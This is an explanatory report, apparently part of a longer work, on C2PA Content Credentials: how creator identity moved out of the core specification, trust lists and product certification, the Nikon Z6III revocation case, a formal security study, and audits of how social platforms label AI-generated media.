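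The published PNG standard still did not include `caBX` in July 2026. The current version was W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (2025), issued two months before Alhassen wrote his message. W3C's *PNG Working Group Charter* (2025) scheduled a first public draft of the Fourth Edition for February 2026 and a finished standard by the end of September. In June, the group's public repository, W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) specification*, still described the Fourth Edition as an editor's draft. Developers therefore have to go to C2PA's specification to learn what the chunk is.

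## Why C2PA stopped recording who made a file

C2PA's current specification has standard places to record the camera and the editing program behind the flood photo, but none for the photographer or the newspaper. Earlier versions had several, which C2PA removed in version 2.0, in January 2024. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now writes the rules for naming people and organisations. News publishers have also set up their own trust list.

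### What the early versions could say

In the introduction to version 1.3, C2PA wrote that provenance lets people disclose "who created or changed an asset", along with what they changed and how. Version 2.0 has almost the same sentence without the "who".

The early versions used "actor" for any participant, including people, organisations, cameras and programs. The newspaper could name the photographer in an assertion called CreativeWork and the editor in the list of actions. It could also attach W3C verifiable credentials and sign the manifest itself. All of this was optional, and a signer could use a pseudonym or stay anonymous.

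The photographer's name in a CreativeWork assertion was unverified text. The signature on the manifest would reveal if somebody changed the name later, but it did not show that the photographer had agreed to the credit or even existed. C2PA's rules also attributed every assertion to the signer, so a software company whose program signed the manifest was formally making a statement about a person it did not know.

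In version 2.0, C2PA redefined actors as hardware or software only. It deleted the names of people from action lists and from the notes attached to assertions, and it removed the section on verifiable credentials and the endorsement assertion. It also required the device or program that builds the claim to sign it. Assertions on the claim's "gathered" list, such as a caption typed by an editor, do not count as the signer's own statements.

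### Who argued for the change

The fullest explanation from the time is *C2PA and Identity* (Scouten, 2024), a talk to the Trust Over IP Foundation, an industry group for digital identity. Scouten gave three reasons. Version 1.4 of the specification ran to 217 pages, and C2PA wanted a shorter one. C2PA also wanted the specification to cover only what a machine can attest to. Finally, CreativeWork did not tie a name securely to the content.

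Scouten and the other people whose views are public all work for Adobe. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), which draws on an interview with Adobe's Andy Parsons, describes the aim as keeping "core technical provenance" separate from questions of identity. Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, wrote in March 2024 that C2PA wanted more outside groups to build extensions. Other members may have pushed just as hard for the removal, but C2PA's meetings are confidential. In its version history, C2PA calls the removal a "philosophical change" but gives no argument for it.

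Privacy was a concern inside C2PA. Its assessment of possible harms, led by WITNESS, warned that some governments issue digital certificates to all their citizens. If a country made journalists sign their work with these certificates, officials could use the signatures to find and persecute them. The assessment also warned that the maker of a compliant tool could still sell its users' information. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory do not say that WITNESS asked for the removal or that the assessment led to it. The documented reasons are about scope and checking, though privacy concerns probably made the change easier to agree on.

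Liability is a plausible motive, but there is even less evidence for it. A camera maker has good reason not to vouch for a stranger's name with its signature, and the "gathered" list means it doesn't have to. Neither Scouten's talk nor the version history mentions legal risk.

Adobe had prepared a replacement before C2PA published version 2.0. Scouten had worked on identity full-time since November 2023 and had shown a preview that December. Some people did not want to wait for it. In the month of the release, an engineer at the media platform Cloudinary wrote in a developer chat that an organisation's identity and reputation were among its most powerful tools, and that he wanted to tie them to its assertions. *Authenticity in journalism in the era of AI*, a post on the Content Authenticity Initiative's forum, urged C2PA to make identity integral to its first deployment because journalistic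 organisations expected it.

### How the identity assertion works

CAWG first met on 20 February 2024. It took over the identity, endorsement, metadata and data mining assertions. Its data mining assertion lets a creator separately permit or refuse data mining, input to an AI model, training generative AI, and training other AI.

The identity assertion adds a signature inside the manifest, separate from the one on the claim. If the newspaper wants its name on the edited flood photo, the process runs as follows:

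1. The editing program prepares its usual assertions, including the hard binding.
2. It makes a list of the assertions that the newspaper will stand behind. The list must include the hard binding, so that nobody can move the newspaper's name to another picture.
3. The newspaper signs the list with its own key.
4. The program puts the list and the signature into an identity assertion and adds it to the manifest.
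5. The program builds the claim, which covers the identity assertion too, and signs it with the program's key.

A validator can then check the program and the newspaper independently. A manifest may hold several identity assertions, such as one for the photographer and one for the newspaper, and a later tool can remove them if someone is in danger. CAWG (2024) decided at a meeting in its first week that the assertion expresses authorship, not copyright ownership.

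At that meeting the group also decided to finish the method for ordinary X.509 certificates before turning to W3C credentials. Version 1.0 of the identity assertion followed in September 2024. Certificates suit organisations, although individuals can get them too. SSL.com's sales page, *CAWG Certificates*, lists one at $49 a year.

Version 1.1 added another method, which uses W3C credentials and is meant mainly for individuals. A freelance photographer, for example, proves to a company called an identity claims aggregator that she controls a social media account or holds an identity document. The aggregator checks each proof and stores the result. Whenever she exports a photo, the aggregator signs a credential for that one file, listing her verified identities and when it checked them. World Privacy Forum gives the example of Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which works with LinkedIn's verification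 service. LinkedIn relies on identity companies such as CLEAR and Persona. A reader who sees the photographer's name is therefore trusting Adobe, LinkedIn and an identity company, but the file contains only Adobe's signature.

Anyone can become an aggregator, so a valid signature from one proves little. The open-source library described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* trusts only aggregators that the developer has explicitly listed. It can check aggregators' credentials but cannot create them.

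In March 2025 CAWG became a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), in collaboration with Trust Over IP. According to DIF's *Creator Assertions* page, Scouten chairs it and only DIF members may participate. It has task forces on trust, consent, user experience and two kinds of credential. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* lists questions still open after version 1.1, as the group works toward 2.0. One is whether an aggregator may add information about a creator after publication. Another is which DID methods the group should recommend or require, which CAWG has to consider because the W3C has not standardised one.

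### The news publishers' list

The news industry adopted a different mechanism without waiting for CAWG to finish. On 13 September 2024, four days after CAWG's version 1.0 was approved, the IPTC launched a list of verified news publishers at a broadcasting fair in Amsterdam. C2PA's specification lets a validator accept additional trust lists, and its advice that products should sign instead of publishers was, in Scouten's words, "strong guidance (but not requirement)". A broadcaster on the IPTC's list could therefore sign the claim itself, which IPTC (2024) called a key requirement for many media outlets.

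To join, a broadcaster fills in a form about itself. Members of the IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union can email it from an address the organisation already knows. Other outlets must apply through an authorised officer and prove their identity. If the IPTC is satisfied, it issues a credential that lasts a year and may be just an email from its managing director. The broadcaster also needs a certificate, which it may get before or after the credential. The IPTC then adds the certificate to the list.

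Under the policy in force since November 2026, IPTC accepts certificates from five issuers: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. The name on the certificate must match the credential. A software vendor's certificate does not qualify if the vendor signs for several organisations, because listing it would make all its customers verified publishers. Expired certificates stay on the list so people can still check old reports.

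IPTC names eight organisations on the list: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions, Ireland's RTÉ, and the news agencies AFP and NTB. More are joining. *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (Quinn, 2025) reports that France Télévisions signs its daily news.

All eight are based in Europe or Canada, and none is a newspaper. Applications are not fully open, and IPTC considers how easily it can confirm an applicant's identity and whether the list already covers its market. Issuers must also confirm that the outlet is a registered organisation in a country they support. This is a sensible defence against impostors, but a newsroom in exile, or one whose government refuses to register it, would struggle to pass. IPTC confirms who the listed publishers are but does not judge their editorial line.

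### One photo with several signers

Fisher (2025), in *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA*, sketches a file that holds both kinds of signature. A Sony camera or Apple's Final Cut Pro signs the claim, and the New York Times signs an identity assertion. This is an illustration, and the New York Times is not among the eight publishers that the IPTC names. The edited flood photo could look much the same:

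| Record in the file | Signer | What the reader can learn | Who decides whether to accept the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's manifest | The camera | A camera took the picture, and when | The validator, normally using C2PA's trust list |
| Editing program's manifest | The program | An AI tool removed a passer-by | The validator, normally using C2PA's trust list |
| Identity assertion in the program's manifest | The newspaper | The newspaper stands behind this version | The validator, using whatever list of publishers it has chosen |

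Validators differ in what they show readers. Adobe's Inspect tool shows both kinds of record. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) attribute the program, actions and ingredients in its display to C2PA's specification, and the creator's identity and AI training preferences to CAWG's.

The IPTC's own validator, Origin Verify, concentrates on the publisher. It shows who owns the signing certificate, whether anyone has tampered with the file, and details such as the caption and publication time. According to IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool*, the validator compares the signature with the publishers' list, and if a valid signature comes from anyone else, it shows the metadata with a message. This works well for a BBC video that the BBC signed directly. But if the editing program signed the flood photo and the newspaper appeared only in the identity assertion, the tool might report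 that the signer was not a verified publisher. The IPTC now keeps supplementary lists for certificates that publishers use in other ways, which may solve this.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site, the other public validator that Fisher names, started with its own temporary list of signers. An IPTC demonstration page checks the same publishers' pictures against both that list and the IPTC's, because a publisher can be on one but not the other.

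### Was the split worth it?

The change most clearly helps people who need to stay anonymous. Every manifest must be signed, but the signature now normally comes from a product, so an activist can publish a video with valid Content Credentials without owning a personal certificate. The manifest doesn't include her name unless somebody adds it.

That protection is limited because a manifest can still contain the time, location and device details. World Privacy Forum quotes an election expert who tested the technology on an observation mission and warned that metadata identifying a particular smartphone and its owner could lead to persecution. A government that wanted names could require CAWG's assertion by law. An aggregator also makes a new credential for each file, so one that kept records would have a dated log of everything its users signed.

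C2PA's job also became more manageable. It has to judge whether cameras and programs handle provenance data properly, which it can test. If it had kept publishers in the core, a committee dominated by technology companies would have had to decide which organizations count as newspapers in each country.

The change has been hardest on publishers and readers. For eight months after version 2.0, there was no finished standard for adding a verified name, and then publishers got two methods almost at once. C2PA has since chosen between them in its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, which directs organisations to a CAWG profile and reserves the claim signature for products that sign on their own behalf. Publishers that joined the IPTC's list to sign the claim may have to change how they work.

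Part of this problem was unavoidable. A list of reliable camera makers doesn't show whether a newspaper is genuine, so validators would have needed a separate decision about publishers even if C2PA had kept everything in one document. But C2PA could have required validators to show users when a file contains a signed name, including one they cannot check, without vetting any publisher itself. The recommendation itself describes the identity behind news content as "often critically important to consumers". Yet a validator may skip any assertion it does not recognize, so a phone app can comply with C2PA's specification while showing the reader the camera and the AI edit but leaving out the newspaper's name.

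## Trust lists, certification and why validators disagree

Anyone can create a key pair, make a certificate that names a famous camera brand, and use them to sign an AI-generated picture of a flood. The signature will be mathematically valid, but a forger cannot easily get a certificate from an issuer on the validator's trust list. C2PA bases its trust model on the signer's identity.

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, the signer has normally been a product such as a camera or a program, so somebody has to vouch for it. C2PA does this through its Conformance Program, which certifies products, and a trust list tied to the program. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), which is mainly about files whose manifest and watermark conflict, points out that a certified product can still sign something untrue. For example, a camera can correctly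 sign a photo of a computer screen. Sony offers photographers an extra check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a display.

### How a product gets certified

C2PA opened the programme in June 2025, by World Privacy Forum's account, and had it fully running later that year. It covers products that write Content Credentials, validators that read them, and certificate issuers. For a company with a new photo editor, the process goes roughly as follows, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and C2PA's own answers to common questions:

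1. The company fills in a form to express interest and signs a legal agreement with C2PA. It does not have to become a member.
2. It sends diagrams and documents as evidence. Because the editor will sign files, the company must also describe how the product generates and stores its keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse.
3. Programme staff work through any questions with the company.
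4. C2PA sets the product's maximum assurance level and adds the product to a public list, which anyone can search online.
5. The company asks an issuer on the C2PA trust list for a certificate. The issuer may want live evidence, such as proof from a device's security hardware that the software is genuine.
6. The issuer writes an assurance level into the certificate. One copy of a product can get a lower level than the product's maximum.

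A product's assurance level indicates how confident others can be that what it signs reflects its intended behaviour. There are currently two levels. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the private key and suits cameras and phones, as the issuer SSL.com explains in *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*. Editing programs and AI services usually fall under level 1. Slides that LF Decentralized Trust published in November 2025 mention four levels, so C2PA probably plans to add two more. Validators don't sign anything, so they don't need a certificate.

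Nobody seems to publish a price for these certificates. C2PA lets issuers set the fees and says only that these may vary by issuer and assurance level. According to SSL.com's guide, each certificate covers one software product, so a company with five programs would need five. SSL.com's $49 certificate for identity assertions is no substitute, because it lets a newspaper put its name to a photo but does not let an editing program sign the claim.

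C2PA says its conformance programme "guarantees interoperability across products". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi programmes. That comparison is generous, since Wi-Fi certification involves testing products. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk given just before the launch, reports that applicants in the first phase would only have to assert that they met the requirements, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly.

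### Freezing the interim list

Version 2.0 provided for an official trust list in January 2024, but C2PA relied on an unofficial, internally maintained list until the Conformance Program began, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. This interim list determined which signers C2PA's public Verify website recognised. Until the end of 2025, joining it was fairly simple because a developer could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask C2PA to add it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*.

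C2PA stopped accepting additions and updates to the interim list on 1 January 2026. SSL.com announced on 18 February, in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), that it was the first publicly trusted issuer to offer production certificates under the new rules. If so, small developers who depended on such issuers may have been unable to buy a usable certificate for seven weeks.

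C2PA lets app developers choose whether to keep using the interim trust list. In apps that do, under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model, a photo always remains valid if the camera signed it while its interim certificate was valid. No validator should trust a photo signed after that certificate expired. An app that consults both lists must show users which one it relied on.

A validator checking a 2025 photo in 2030 will need a time-stamp from an outside service to prove that the camera signed it in 2025. C2PA lets cameras sign photos offline, but an offline camera cannot normally reach such a service, so its photos could become unverifiable once the camera's certificate expires.

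The Content Authenticity Initiative's undated guide *Trust lists* describes the Verify site as still using the interim list, though C2PA may have switched it since. Certified validators must use the official list.

### Two correct apps, one photo

Suppose the photographer took the flood photo in October 2025 with a camera whose certificate came from an issuer on the interim list. The certificate expired in March 2026, but the file has a time-stamp from October. In December 2026 two readers open the original photo in different apps that both follow C2PA's specification.

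| Check | First app | Second app |
|---|---|---|
| Can the app find and decode the manifest? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the picture match its hash? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the signature match the camera's key? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the certificate valid at the time? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the app accept the issuer? | Yes, it still uses the interim list | No, it uses only the official list |
| What does the reader learn? | A camera took the picture, under older rules | The signer is unknown |

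Both apps work correctly, and both developers have followed the rules. If the editor had first opened the photo in a certified program, both apps would accept that program's newer manifest. They would then rely partly on that program's check of the camera's record, which depends on the trust lists a third developer chose.

Differences between versions can cause the same kind of disagreement. An app that still supports C2PA's original method of hashing video could confirm that an early clip of the street was intact, while an app built only for version 2.0 might not be able to.

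c2pa-explorations' draft proposal *Trust List Information* suggests that a signer outside C2PA's list could link to the list it does belong to, such as the IPTC's for news publishers. An app that would otherwise show only "unknown signer" could then explain who vouches for the signer. The link would prove nothing by itself, because a forger could invent a list and link to it. It also wouldn't help with existing photos, since signers would have to add the link when they sign.

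### Nikon withdraws its certificates

A trust list is useful only if mistakes can be corrected. Issuers do this by revoking a certificate, which marks it as invalid before it expires. A 2025 case involving Nikon tested this process publicly.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera with an "Authenticity Service" that signed photos in C2PA's format (Nikon, 2025). Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that he could get the camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

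Horshack produced a false manifest without breaking any cryptography, using signatures from a genuine Nikon camera with a genuine key. C2PA states in its FAQ that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. That is true of altering a signed manifest, but not of every way to produce a false one.

The suspension only stopped more cameras from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. Later that month Nikon emailed customers to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, so honest customers' photos lost their credentials along with the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email, which warned that the credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

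This part of the response was quick, and Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. But people viewing the pictures often weren't told about the revocation. C2PA's software development kit included code to check for revoked certificates, but the available validators did not run it by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make it the default.

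The problem was still there the following spring. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, looked at a forgery of Horshack's in two certified validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's forced check was already failing in September.)

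Time-stamps let a validator confirm that a camera signed a photo before its certificate was revoked. This is useful if a thief stole the key on a known date, but the Z6III's fault was there from the first day, so photos from before the revocation deserve no more trust than later ones. Unless the issuer backdated the revocation, a validator that relied on the early time-stamps would accept files Nikon had disowned.

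*Nikon Image Space is no more* (Nikon Rumors, August 2026) reports that Nikon had still not restored the service a year later. *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (Nikon Rumors, 2026) reproduces the change list for the camera's October firmware, which covers lenses, menus and exposure but does not mention provenance.

### A formal analysis of the specification

The comparison of the two validators is part of a wider security study, published in April 2026 and revised in June. Most of its authors are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). One is at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, runs an online photo forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the certification programme.

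They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA. Formal methods use a mathematical model of a protocol to find weaknesses that would affect every product built to it, whereas ordinary testing can show that a particular product fails on a particular file. The researchers used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that works from a description of what each party sends and receives. The parties include the camera or other product that signs the claim, the time-stamping service and the validator.

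The program models an attacker who can intercept, replace and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. It starts from what one party has seen, for example a validator that has just accepted a manifest, and works out every essentially different course of events that could have led there. The protocol guarantees that the camera and the validator agree if they have the same values in every case, and a single case in which they differ reveals a flaw.

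The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a February 2026 summary of the work, reports that the camera and the validator agree on the assertions but not on the time-stamp. Nothing the camera signs refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. An honest time-stamping service certifies only the current time, so the replacement should only make a photo look newer, which could still help someone pass off last year's flood as this week's.

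The full study judges the whole system against five goals. Golaszewski and colleagues find that C2PA claims only the first two, and they argue that any such system needs the other three as well:

- **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with the Content Credentials.
- **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
- **Timestamp agreement:** the signing product and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
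- **Validator consistency:** certified validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. The February summary was milder, concluding that C2PA did make assertions tamper-evident. The later conclusion about the two claimed goals rests largely on revocation. If a signer's key is safe, changing the signer's statements still makes the check fail. But if an attacker has a compromised key and the validator does not check for revocation, the attacker can sign any statement about any picture. The study does not fault the underlying cryptography, which it calls "battle tested".

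The strong file integrity failure is easier to see. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's GPS location in a section that the hash skips. The researchers changed the location in one photo, and a certified validator from ProofMode, the evidence tool WITNESS has worked on, displayed the false location without a warning. This breaches neither of the goals C2PA claims, because weak file integrity excludes such sections by definition. A reader who sees a location next to a valid signature is unlikely to know that the hash doesn't cover it.

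Even if the two apps in the table fully met the goal of validator consistency, they could still give their readers opposite answers because they use different trust lists.

Some genuine files have stopped validating. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

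### Faults in the text and faults in its use

C2PA does not appear to have replied to the study publicly, but version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro both incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions. One was probably the field that lets a tool declare which version it used, because the researchers had criticized the lack of this information in claims in their February summary. The researchers say version 2.4, which they date to April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

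Most of the problems come from what the specification permits combined with what developers then did.

| Problem | What the text allows | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Validators accept revoked certificates | Checking is optional | Developers left the check off, although the code existed |
| Attackers can replace time-stamps | The signed data does not refer to the time-stamp | Validators show the date without a caution |
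| Attackers can change a photo's location | The hash may skip ordinary metadata | Google stored the location there, and a validator displayed it |
| Validators contradict each other | Many optional features, and leave to ignore malformed fields | Certification did not catch the differences |
| Genuine files stop validating | Time-stamps are optional | Some certificates expired within months |

C2PA makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. It permits only an online check, in which the app asks about one certificate, so whoever answers may learn that somebody is viewing a file signed with it. C2PA forbids the alternative, in which an issuer publishes a list of all revoked certificates for apps to download and search privately. The researchers argue that such lists protect privacy much better, and they seem right about that. Even if the lists became unwieldy because millions of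 phones and cameras each had a certificate, as C2PA might object, that would be a reason to design a better list rather than do without one.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the certification programme sets no security requirements for validators, relies largely on companies' self-reporting, and does not examine a product's behaviour or source code. This weakens the claim in the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2026 review that certification ensures consistent behaviour. Level 2 does not guarantee accurate credentials either. Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) presents an AI-generated image whose credentials identify it as an unedited photo from Google's level 2 camera app.

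The researchers want C2PA to require revocation checks, tie time-stamps to the content, protect the whole file and bring in independent auditors. Until then, they advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice may be too broad for journalism, because a picture desk that knows its photographers and requires the revocation check is in a much better position than a reader looking at a badge on a phone.

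### Who is shut out

Almost anyone can read Content Credentials. The specification and the official trust list are free to download, and a developer can build a validator without asking C2PA. Writing credentials that other people's software will accept is much harder, because only certified products can get the necessary certificates.

A small company must prepare security documents, sign a legal agreement and pay a fee that it cannot look up in advance. It may also be unable to reach the higher assurance level, level 2, because mobile apps can currently do so only on Android, according to a Google statement that Buchanan quotes. A newspaper that accepted only level 2 photos would reject pictures from every independent iPhone camera app.

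A more basic difficulty is that open-source programs can't hide a signing key in their code, because anyone can read it and build a copy. A project could keep the key on a server and sign files for its users, but then it would need money to run the server and its users would need a connection. A volunteer group may also have no legal entity to sign C2PA's agreement. ProofMode's validator shows that the programme isn't reserved for large technology companies, although validators don't need signing keys.

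A newsroom in a poorer country does not need its own certificate if its cameras and software are certified. If it relies on old cameras, cheap phones and free editing programs, its photos will have no credentials or will be marked as coming from an "unknown signer". Until the end of 2025, it could buy a certificate for its own tool and apply to join the interim list, but now the tool has to pass certification. This will matter more if people come to see missing credentials as suspicious.

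More trust lists would help some of these groups. A regional press association could set up its own, as the IPTC did, and C2PA allows validators to add it. But app makers would have to choose to load it, and if only some did, more apps would disagree like the two in the table. Making it cheaper to join the existing list would avoid that problem. C2PA already offers non-profits a reduced membership rate, but it has announced no similar discount for certificates and lets issuers set their prices.

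## What platforms do with provenance data

A certified camera and a certified editing program may both sign the flood photo correctly, but most readers will see it on a social media site. The large sites that researchers have tested usually remove the manifest, though some read it first and add a label. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-made files to four of the largest platforms in September 2026, and the platforms labelled 61% of them. That is a higher share than a year earlier, but the labels give readers much less information than a manifest would.

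### From upload to screen

A file can lose its Content Credentials before anyone uploads it. When The Decoder saved a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them.

A platform's software has to look for provenance data when a file is uploaded. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed the policies of 40 platforms and found nine that described detecting AI content through signals in the file, such as Content Credentials. In May 2024, TikTok promised to "instantly recognize and label" such files (Tubefilter, 2024).

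Software that reads one kind of signal may miss another. Meta's image generator marks its pictures with an IPTC code in ordinary metadata. IPTC noted in 2026 that Instagram recognised some of these pictures but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both put the same kind of code inside a C2PA manifest, yet Pinterest recognised OpenAI's but not Google's.

Platforms usually shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, so the hash in the original manifest no longer matches. To keep the history intact, the platform would have to sign a new manifest.

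Few sites seem to do this. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, both as Content Credentials and as ordinary metadata. If someone reposted a TikTok video elsewhere, the next site could read that label, but the label would not restore the data that the camera or newspaper had signed.

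Platforms also differ in what they show. In early 2026, Young and colleagues shared one signed picture on five platforms. LinkedIn automatically displayed the Content Credentials icon, which opened the details when clicked. In their screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user declared the picture as AI content, so readers relied on the uploader to disclose it.

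Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. So even a site that read the flood photo's manifest correctly might reduce the camera's record, the time and the removal of the passer-by to the words "AI info", and show those words only to people who click through to the description.

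### The tests, newest first

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. Fifteen contained machine-readable signals, including 11 with Content Credentials that a public validator could read. The researchers posted the files from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, waited 24 hours and counted the labels. YouTube took only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them.

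Their file-by-file results show that platforms labelled signed files more often. The platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads with readable Content Credentials (74%) and eight of the other 21 (38%). Instagram labelled all 11 signed files. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's signed files, although it lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods. YouTube didn't label signed videos from OpenAI and from Grok, X's AI tool, but it did label a Luma video that had only a visible watermark, probably using the internal detection system it introduced in May. A label on a signed file therefore doesn't prove that the platform read the manifest.

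The sample is small. One file changes Instagram's rate by six percentage points and YouTube's by more than 12.

The same researchers also collected 10,722 posts by other people, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "politician", and examined 500 by hand. Among the posts from those searches they found 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered media that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 had a platform label. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. It is unsurprising that the labeling rate was lower than in the upload test, because that test used untouched files, while people who post deepfakes may strip the signals or choose tools that add none. The true rate could be lower still, since the researchers counted only pictures with clear signs of generation and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

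In July 2026, Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis tested a detection tool that Meta had previewed that week (*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, 2026). Sarwar reports that the tool failed to identify more than half of the pictures after Reuters cropped them (*Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse Image AI*, 2026). Instagram's labels may not depend on this tool, but cropping is one of the most common things people do to a picture before posting it.

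In March 2026, the online publication Indicator audited how Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI-generated content by posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 posts. Results also depended on how Indicator made each file and which device it used to upload it.

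Instagram has probably improved a lot since then. In September it labelled all five files from the same three companies' tools. Five files are too few to establish a rate, but if Instagram still labelled only one in seven, it would be extremely unlikely to label all five. TikTok labelled three of those five and YouTube one of two, which is similar to or slightly better than what Indicator found.

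Indicator published its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts on the same five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

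The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a simpler test. The Post made one Sora video, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, putting "Altered or synthetic content" in the description without mentioning AI. A test with one video cannot show how often a platform applies labels.

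### Seats on the committee and behaviour on the site

| Platform | Owner's position in C2PA | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Steering committee (Meta) | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | Steering committee (Google) | About half | 5 of 8 |
| LinkedIn | Steering committee (Microsoft) | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | Steering committee since July 2026 | About a third | 10 of 17 |
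| Pinterest | No steering seat | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Non-voting contributor | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Of the four platforms in the September test, X is the least involved in C2PA and had the lowest score. Otherwise, a seat on the C2PA committee predicts little about how well a platform scores. In the March test, Pinterest, which had no seat, did as well as LinkedIn, and Instagram did worst even though its owner, Meta, had been on the committee for 18 months.

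Meta is the clearest mismatch, because it can vote on every new version of the Content Credentials specification but had not applied it to its own AI images. Indicator noticed in March that images from Meta's generator did not seem to have Content Credentials, and the one that Rijsbosch and colleagues made in September had none either, only the editable IPTC code.

The Post reported in 2025 that OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers did not add Content Credentials. By September 2026, a Sora video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer playground had them.

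Joining a standards committee does not oblige a company to display provenance data in its products. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

### What a missing credential tells a reader

Platforms are only partly responsible for how rarely readers see Content Credentials. Suppose that cameras and programs sign 10% of the genuine photos people post, that half of those manifests survive other apps and the upload, and that the platform displays something for 60% of the ones that survive. Readers then see provenance information on 3% of genuine photos:

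0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03

These figures are invented, although 60% is close to the overall labelling rate in the September test. Because the shares multiply, no company can fix the result alone. The total would rise only to 5% if the platform displayed every surviving manifest, and to 30% if every camera signed but nothing else changed.

Suppose a reader scrolls through 1,000 pictures of the flood, of which 800 are genuine and 200 are AI fakes without credentials. With the 3% figure, 24 genuine photos show credentials and 776 do not. A picture without credentials therefore has a 200 in 976 chance of being fake, or 20.5%, compared with 20% before she checked. If 90% of genuine photos showed credentials, only 80 would lack them, and the chance would be 200 in 280, or 71%, which would make a missing icon a serious warning.

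The real share of signed photos may be well below 10%. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* describes a two-week test in 2025 of a browser extension that displays Content Credentials. The extension was mostly useless because almost no published photos had them. Camera makers and news publishers were each waiting for the other to adopt the system. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits.

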